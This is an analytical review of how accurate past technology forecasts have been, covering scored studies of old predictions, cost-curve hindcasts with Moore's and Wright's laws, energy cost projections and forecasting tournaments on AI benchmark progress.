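In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") or 2 ("Okay") meant that the innovation had arrived, and a 3 meant "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate. This cutoff is fairly strict, because a forecast that six experts rated "Okay" and two rated "Not Yet" would average 2.25 and fail.

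About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters had a trend to follow. If so, simply extending that trend might have worked as well, and the 80% success rate may reflect little skill.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argued that Kahn and Wiener had been hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates in their list of innovations. If that means they gave each innovation about a 92.5% chance, their Brier score was 0.47 (lower is better), while someone who gave each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considered a milder reading, in which they thought each innovation 65–90% likely.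 But they published a separate list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to 83%, so they presumably thought those on the main list were likelier than that. Even at 75% each, their Brier score would have been 0.34.

### Scoring forecasts by date

The Tauri Group, a US consultancy later called Bryce Space and Technology, scored many more forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the first round, which covered about 300. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

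About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to a summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only lead time and forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Experts' forecasts were most accurate about whether an event would happen, and forecasts made with numerical methods were most accurate about when.

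New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the second round, which Carie Mullins led in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods were significantly more accurate than a random guess, and short-term forecasts were again more accurate than longer-term ones.

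Fye and colleagues also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess, which the philosophy paper *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites as evidence that the distant future is hard to predict. How bad this result is depends on how a random guess is defined. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) explains the calculation for a follow-up study that reused the earlier tests. The calculation assumes that each event happens within a 59-year span. A 20-year forecast succeeds if the event falls in a 12-year window, so a random guess has a 12/59 chance of success, or about 20%. Averaged over lead times from 1 to 36 years, the chance is 21%.

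This baseline may be too low or too high for long forecasts. They have wider windows, so for lead times of 10 to 36 years the success rate expected by chance is closer to 25%. But the calculation assumes that every event eventually happens, and only 236 of the 423 events in Mullins's statistical analysis had happened. Allowing for that reduces the 25% to about 14%. So a success rate of 14% could be well below chance or equal to it.

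The follow-up study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, looked only at forecasts made for at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population, the economy, energy and other subjects as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team checked, 35% succeeded. The rate for technology was 37%, more than twice what Fye and colleagues had found for long-term forecasts. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for analytical rigor, which may explain some of the difference.

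The success rate in this study was about the same at all lead times: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the scoring rule allowed a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only a six-year one. This suggests that the typical error in years grew roughly in proportion to the lead time.

Mullins concluded that all the forecasting methods were more accurate than a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the test can't show that. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than a random guess, and when the test didn't show that a method was worse, took this as evidence that it was better. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time. Four other methods beat 21% by more than luck would easily explain, though Mullins had first removed 12 outliers, all of them failures.

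She also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. However, this leaves out the 187 forecast events that had not happened. Forecasts of inventions that never came were too optimistic.

### Strict and lenient scorers

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher success rate. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. They dropped statements too vague to check and rewrote hedged ones as plain predictions. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information technologies such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns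 and armor.

A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. The scientists did not have to check when it had arrived, so a forecast could not be marked wrong for being too cautious. Some forecasts also look easy. One source predicted in 1996 that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had received its first stealthy cruise missiles in 1990.

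For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to check forecasters who were not famous for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same author's dated ones. Of the predictions at least 30 years ahead that Arb could clearly call right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. These would fall to 35%, 40% and 28% if ambiguous cases and near misses counted as wrong.

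Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record, thought Clarke's was solid and found Heinlein's "really bad". Because there was no baseline, Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right and Asimov 48%, both higher than their overall rates. The samples are small, but if the ratings measured difficulty well, accuracy should normally be lower on difficult predictions. The raters knew what had happened since, which makes it hard to judge how likely something looked in 1964.

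In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu scored people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The best was Patrick Dixon, with 10% of his predictions correct. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological "singularity", had claimed 86% accuracy, and an article repeating the claim cited a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored that list and found 7% correct.

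Differences in forecasting ability can't explain a gap between 86% and 7% on the same list. Scorers differ even when they use the same scoring rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model apply Arb's rule to a newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb picked out ten of the same predictions and gave the same score to seven of them.

| Scorer | Forecasts | Lead time | Rule for success | Success rate |
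|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 years | Average expert rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Part of a set of about 300 | Over 10 years | Right date, within 30% of lead time | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects | 10 years or more | Right date, within 30% of lead time | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 years | Working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
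| Karnofsky | 389 by three writers | 30 years or more | Judged right, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |
| Luu | Kurzweil's list on Wikipedia | Varied | Came true as written, even if for a different reason | 7% |

Despite these differences, Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than others.

### Did later or better-funded forecasts do better?

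Mullins's results allow a rough comparison of older and newer forecasts, though none of these researchers set out to test whether forecasts had improved over time. The table groups the 16 documents by publication date.

| Published | Documents | Successful forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| 1970s | 7 | 66 of 178 | 37% |
| 1980s | 3 | 27 of 66 | 41% |
| 1990–2000 | 3 | 19 of 54 | 35% |

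The rise in the success rate from the 1960s to the 1980s depends on one 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, in which 11 of 61 forecasts succeeded. Without it, the rate for the 1960s would be 40%. The table therefore shows no clear improvement over three decades, though the documents differ too much in subject for us to rule out a small one.

Big projects did not have unusually high success rates either. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980), a study by US federal agencies that relied on computer models, had a success rate of 37%. Kahn and Wiener's book, written at a think tank, had a rate of 38%. *Facing the Future* (1979), from a large international project at the OECD, had a rate of 25%, as did a United Nations study led by the economist Wassily Leontief. Subject matter could explain much of this, since economic forecasts had the lowest success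 rate of any subject in Mullins's data, at 18%.

Kott and Perconti could have made a more direct comparison, because their five sources were all about the same year and ranged from a novel to the work of a group of Army officers who had studied future warfare for two years. But they chose not to compare the sources, partly because a novelist's main aim is to entertain.

Forecasting method seems to matter more than date or budget. Mullins's results by method are:

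| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 3 | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 1 | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 5 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 4 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 61 | 16% |

Forecasts based on numerical trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert opinion, but not significantly better than models. Their scores varied widely, from 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% in a NASA report on space. The expert opinions came almost entirely from Gordon and Helmer's study, an early use of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

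Another Delphi study did much better. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 panel that predicted nine scenarios for mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The mental health panel only had to say whether something would happen, while Gordon and Helmer's panel also had to get the date roughly right. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

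Forecasters also need to use trends carefully. Kurzweil relied on them heavily, and in 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually, but Luu points out that it was only about 0.2 years in the United States. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

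Adding more information or expert attention does not always help. Mullins cites an older study in which experts who adjusted statistical forecasts made them less accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested a statistical model that uses four measures of a technology's past progress. Adding 20 indicators about products made its forecasts worse in most of the 19 years tested. Kott and Perconti cite case studies from 2015 in which frequent revision improved accuracy, but a revised forecast also has a shorter lead time.

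Luu thinks people can make more accurate forecasts by learning a subject deeply and studying their own past mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge, who did both, got about half of his nine predictions right, and early Microsoft executives foresaw much of how the internet would develop. But Luu chose these people from memory because they had been right, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

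Karnofsky makes a similar argument about AI. The science fiction writers got a fair number of predictions right with very little effort, so he expects the much more careful recent work on AI to do better. That is plausible, but his data can't test it, because none of the three writers tried a more careful method. The large projects in Mullins's data don't support the argument, since overall they succeeded no more often than the other documents.

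People who forecast AI show little sign of learning from earlier forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in early surveys, experts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. Their answers could have been reasonable, because if an event has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median forecast is always about 20 years away. But in that case, each new survey adds little information.

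### Why the evidence is weak

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it difficult to learn much of value from it. He gives seven reasons, which weaken some results more than others.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer's panel predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins tried to limit the problem with fixed rules for interpreting common phrases, but 41% of her verified forecasts still needed at least moderate interpretation. Vagueness makes the overall success rates unreliable. Comparisons within one study, where the same people apply the same rules, are less affected unless some methods produce vaguer forecasts than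 others. Forecasts based on numerical trends are easier to check than expert opinions, so they may have scored better partly because they were worded more clearly.

Some precise forecasts are also hard to check because nobody kept the right records. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts it considered specific enough. The success rate for the whole set could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if all the unverified forecasts failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. This range is wide enough to account for most of the differences between decades and between methods.

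Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration or Brier scores. Kott and Perconti made this worse by removing phrases such as "it is possible", so a forecaster who expressed doubt could be marked wrong. The lack of probabilities particularly weakens claims that forecasters were overconfident, including Muehlhauser's claim about Kahn and Wiener, whose confidence he had to infer from a few sentences.

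The lack of a baseline is the most serious problem for measuring skill. Without one, Kott and Perconti's 76% success rate could reflect less skill than a 14% rate on harder questions. Muehlhauser finds the random-guess baselines used by Fye and Mullins unconvincing. A better baseline would be a forecast that existing trends would continue, or a poll of educated people taken at the time, but few of the old studies provide either.

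Most scorers also check only what forecasters predicted and ignore the technologies they missed. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. One measure that counts misses is the critical success index, which divides correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. If a system flags 100 research topics, 40 of them take off, and it misses another 60 that do, its index is 40/160, or 25%.

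*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) found only one line of work that had scored forecasts of new research topics against an external threshold, which IARPA had set for a programme on emerging technologies. In 2020 its researchers tested three-year forecasts for about 100,000 groups of related papers, and the forecasts passed the threshold in six of nine fields. But these were hindcasts, or forecasts of years that had already passed, and the 2026 paper proposes sealing predictions in advance instead.

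Muehlhauser also notes that nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so differences in accuracy may come from the subject, the forecasters or the period. This badly weakens the finding that expert opinion does worst, since that finding rests almost entirely on one report. The same problem affects Mullins's conclusion that no combination of attributes could predict which forecasts would succeed. She accepted only models that explained at least 80% of the variation, which few models of human affairs could do. In the contest on school grades, the best entry explained about 19%.

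His last two reasons are that most of the old forecasters had little reason to try hard for accuracy, because nobody planned to check their work, and that they lacked the training and methods available today. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies, or their funders, had ever gone back to score them. Both points weaken the pessimistic results more than the optimistic ones, since people who expect to be scored might do better. The Good Judgment data can't show whether this holds for long-range forecasts, because they cover lead times of about a year at most.

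## Tests on technology cost and performance curves

Among the old forecasts that Mullins scored, the ones based on numerical trends came true more often than those based on scenarios or expert opinion. But there were only 80 of them, and they were made by different people about different subjects. Researchers can test trend forecasting on a much larger scale with hindcasts. In a hindcast, they take a technology's cost record, hide everything after a chosen year, extrapolate from the rest and compare the result with what followed. One record can supply dozens of forecasts, all made in the same way.

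### Two rules for extrapolating costs

The original Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters now use the name for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0\, e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting cost and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. For solar panels, $\mu$ has been about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year.

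Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of airplanes. It ties cost to cumulative production, $Z$, the total amount ever made:

$$p = p_0 \left(\frac{Z}{Z_0}\right)^{\omega}$$

An experience curve assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the exponent $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling reduces the cost by about 23% ($2^{-0.38} \approx 0.77$).

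If Wright's law is causal, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, while under Moore's law costs fall at the same pace however much anyone buys. The two laws still give the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially. If $Z$ grows at a steady rate $r$, then $Z/Z_0 = e^{rt}$, and Wright's law becomes $p = p_0\, e^{\omega r t}$, which is Moore's law with $\mu = \omega r$. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found $r$ = 0.318, so $\omega r$ is −0.121, the same as their direct estimate of $\mu$.

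### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from industrial chemicals and computer memory to beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. For every year in a technology's record, the team fitted each rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

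Wright's law was slightly more accurate than the others, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule based on annual production, which allows for economies of scale but not accumulated experience, did worse at short lead times. Adding variables didn't help. A rule that combined annual and cumulative production did worse at long lead times. Another that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the main comparison. With records this short, an extra variable mostly fits noise in the past data.

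Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, so years of refining the rule would have done little to improve accuracy.

Errors also grew steadily with lead time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two for 2020, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents, and a factor of about five for 2030.

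### How errors grow with lead time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They assumed that the logarithm of cost, $y$, follows a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n$ with variance $K^2$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is today's value plus $\tau$ times that estimate, $\hat\mu$. The error is then

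$$\tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The first part comes from misjudging the trend. An average of $m$ independent changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying by $\tau$ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. The second part is the sum of $\tau$ future shocks, which has a variance of $\tau K^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

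For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a $K$ of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes ending in 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way on the logarithmic scale, from the central forecast divided by 2.9 to the central forecast multiplied by 2.9.

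Unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next, so real shocks are not quite independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore also let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The table shows forecasts from 2013 with and without this carryover, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
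| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 1.01 | 0.20 to 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.87 | 0.07 to 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 1.07 |

The central ten-year forecast for the cost of a module in 2023 was $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical cost that year at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was therefore too high by about half a standard deviation, while a forecast of no change would have been more than three times too high. This test covers only one technology, and a famous success.

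Faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. The price of computer memory (DRAM) fell by about 36% a year over the period studied, with a $K$ of 0.38. The formula's central forecast is a 90-fold fall over ten years, but the 95% range runs from 6-fold to 1,300-fold, so a planner could be sure that memory would get much cheaper but not by how much.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if yearly shocks were independent. To match the size of the errors, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks carried over from one year to the next more strongly than they did, on average, in the individual records. There were also signs that costs fell more slowly than forecast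 beyond about 11 years.

The formula also implies that these forecasts become more skillful with lead time, relative to a no-change baseline, because a cost trend accumulates in proportion to time while random shocks partly cancel out. If the solar trend holds, a no-change forecast has an expected squared error of $\mu^2\tau^2 + K^2\tau$, so the skill of the extrapolation is 0.64 at five years, 0.76 at ten and 0.84 at twenty. Weather forecasts, by contrast, lose skill with lead time because their errors grow exponentially until the forecasts are useless.

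Most of this skill takes almost no effort, however, since anyone with a price record can extend the trend. These rules have no skill when compared with a continued trend, so further effort is worthwhile only if it produces a better forecast than the trend does.

### What more data can do

More historical data reduces only the $\tau^2/m$ part of the error. The table shows the effect on a ten-year forecast with the solar value of $K$, assuming independent shocks and a constant trend.

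| Yearly changes in the record | Standard deviation of the error | 95% range: divide and multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| 33 | 0.54 | 2.9 |
| 66 | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 2.5 |

Estimating the trend from 33 yearly changes instead of 5 cuts the forecast error by a third. Doubling the record from there cuts it by only 6%, and even an infinite record would leave an error with a standard deviation of 0.47. Uncertainty about the trend accounts for most of the variance only when the lead time is longer than the record, as it often is for a new technology. For an old technology, most of the error comes from future shocks.

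Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell roughly as predicted when they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. Few technologies had enough data to test longer records. Old data help only while the trend stays the same. Researchers can search for lost records, but they can't speed up the arrival of new data.

A forecaster who uses only past costs cannot reduce the remaining error, $K^2\tau$, but someone who knew why costs jumped in certain years might foresee some of the next jumps. Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research spending and patents to improve forecasts, but attempts to use more data have had mixed results. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs and forecast each component separately. For solar power, this did about as well as a simple learning curve. Their data on solar installation costs covered 42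 countries, but the costs moved so closely together that they gave less information than ten independent records would.

Collecting data on many technologies has also allowed researchers to run thousands of hindcasts, which show whether the error ranges are the right width. The additional data do not change the central forecast for solar modules, which depends only on solar data.

### Does it help to know about production?

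Lafond and colleagues derived the same kind of formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. If $X$ is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, the variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum X_{\text{future}}\right)^2}{\sum X_{\text{past}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the yearly shocks that production does not explain. When production grows at a constant rate, the bracket reduces to $\tau + \tau^2/m$, as before. Wright's law has an advantage when growth has varied a lot, because the forecaster can then see how costs respond. But cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths out the ups and downs. For solar modules, $\sigma$ was 0.145 and $K$ was 0.153, so knowing production made the yearly shocks only about 5% smaller.

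In the hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future production figures. A real forecaster has to predict production too, which can be difficult. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped growth curves and estimated a 90% probability that solar power would supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. The upper figure is 16 times the lower. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, Wright's law would give a nearly threefold range of module costs.

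The two rules may soon give different forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost $8 per megawatt-hour if costs follow Moore's law and $12 to $15 if they follow Wright's law under plausible paths to clean energy. A slowdown would also help researchers tell which rule is right, which has been hard because production of the technologies studied nearly always grew exponentially.

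Wright's law is more useful than a time trend for deciding whether to subsidise a technology, but only if production lowers costs. The relation could partly run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of American production in the Second World War, when military demand drove output. It found evidence that higher demand lowered costs, and that a time trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law did.

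### Experts against models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' probability forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. They scored both against actual costs in 2019, with lead times of up to ten years.

The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The models' 90% ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The experts generally gave narrower ranges, so they were overconfident.

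Both methods were too pessimistic about progress in five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policy and market changes across the energy sector probably made costs fall faster than past data implied. Because such changes can affect many technologies at once, the six results are not independent, and the team warns against concluding that models beat experts in general.

Experts have also revised their forecasts substantially. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, a 2020 survey, wind specialists expected costs in 2050 to be half what a similar survey had predicted five years earlier. Experts can underestimate costs too. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

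Asking experts about a technology's design may work better than asking them to forecast its cost. A new technology has no cost record to extrapolate, so researchers have asked experts to rate how complex its design is and how much each installation must be customised. The researchers then looked up how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that when researchers tested this method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. Engineers can judge a design from what they know today, but to forecast its cost they must also guess how an industry will develop.

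### Why official scenarios underestimated solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios to 2030 and beyond. A study of all editions from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine in 2025, found that their projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but vastly underestimated the growth of solar power.

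A chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra shows how this happened. His colleague Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each edition started from the latest installation figures and assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. In effect, the agency was using a no-change forecast for a quantity that was growing by about 30% a year, a rate that multiplies it by 3.7 in five years.

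The IEA's scenarios describe what would follow from particular policies, so some of the gap reflects policies that governments adopted later. In 2022 the agency forecast 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years before, and it attributed the change to a wave of new policies (Gabbatiss 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*). But new policies alone are unlikely to explain why its forecasts erred in the same direction for so many years.

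Climate researchers' models had a similar bias. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models used in reports by the UN's climate panel. In 85% of the scenarios, solar power cost more than their median forecast, and some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. The main reason was that the scenarios started from outdated costs. When Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs, most scenarios came close to the median forecast. Updating one input would have removed much of the error with very little effort. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) also found that many published projections for solar power and batteries were still too pessimistic.

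### Selection, broken trends and social effects

The technologies in these tests are not a representative sample. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, and a technology that failed early rarely leaves such a record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They chose these using the full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The results are therefore better evidence of how well one can forecast a technology that keeps improving than of how to tell in advance which ones will.

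Trends can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but that costs began to fall faster with each doubling around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This depends on the faster pace continuing, and a 2009 forecast that extended the old pace would have been too pessimistic.

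Some breaks in a cost trend are easier to see in the costs of the components. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but that the cost of installing them has not fallen in decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, installation makes up more of the total, so they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single trend line through total costs would miss this leveling off. Forecasting the components separately changes the forecast substantially, but it will take decades to learn whether the new forecast is more accurate.

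Forecasters must also decide which units to count together. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. Even with the same learning rate, its projections differed greatly depending on whether it assumed that manufacturers in different regions, or of different designs, learn from each other. For a young technology, the data cannot yet show which assumption is right, so the error formula, which assumes the model is correct, understates the uncertainty.

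Finally, a cost curve forecasts only cost. Memory and processors became cheaper at a fairly regular pace for decades, yet economists were late to notice that computers had raised US productivity growth in the 1990s. Similarly, the cost of solar electricity leaves out the cost of the storage a grid needs after dark. Extrapolated AI benchmark scores have the same limitation, since a capability's effect depends on who adopts it and what they change to use it.

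## The record of forecasts about AI progress

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast specific facts about AI, such as the best score on a given test by a given date, and later checked the answers. The record is short, since few of the scored forecasts looked more than three years ahead. But later rounds drew more people and used more elaborate methods than the first, so if effort made AI forecasts more accurate, the later rounds should have had smaller errors.

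### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics, made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

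| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast had a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

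The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

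Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do on AI alone. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", and none that it beat "the current trend continues".

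The institute also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The test could have missed a modest link because there were so few questions and participants differed so little in skill. For now, though, the short-run scores give no reason to trust someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely more or less than someone who doesn't.

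### Forecasts of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers score AI models. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised an early forecasting contest with forecasters from the company Hypermind and a $5,000 prize pool for each question. They predicted the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) scored the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far outside the range they had thought plausible. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, but slower on making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

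Lack of effort does not seem to explain the misses. Steinhardt had also paid the elite forecasting team Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. But the 50.3% result came out on the day the 2022 question closed, raising the best score from about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, its forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

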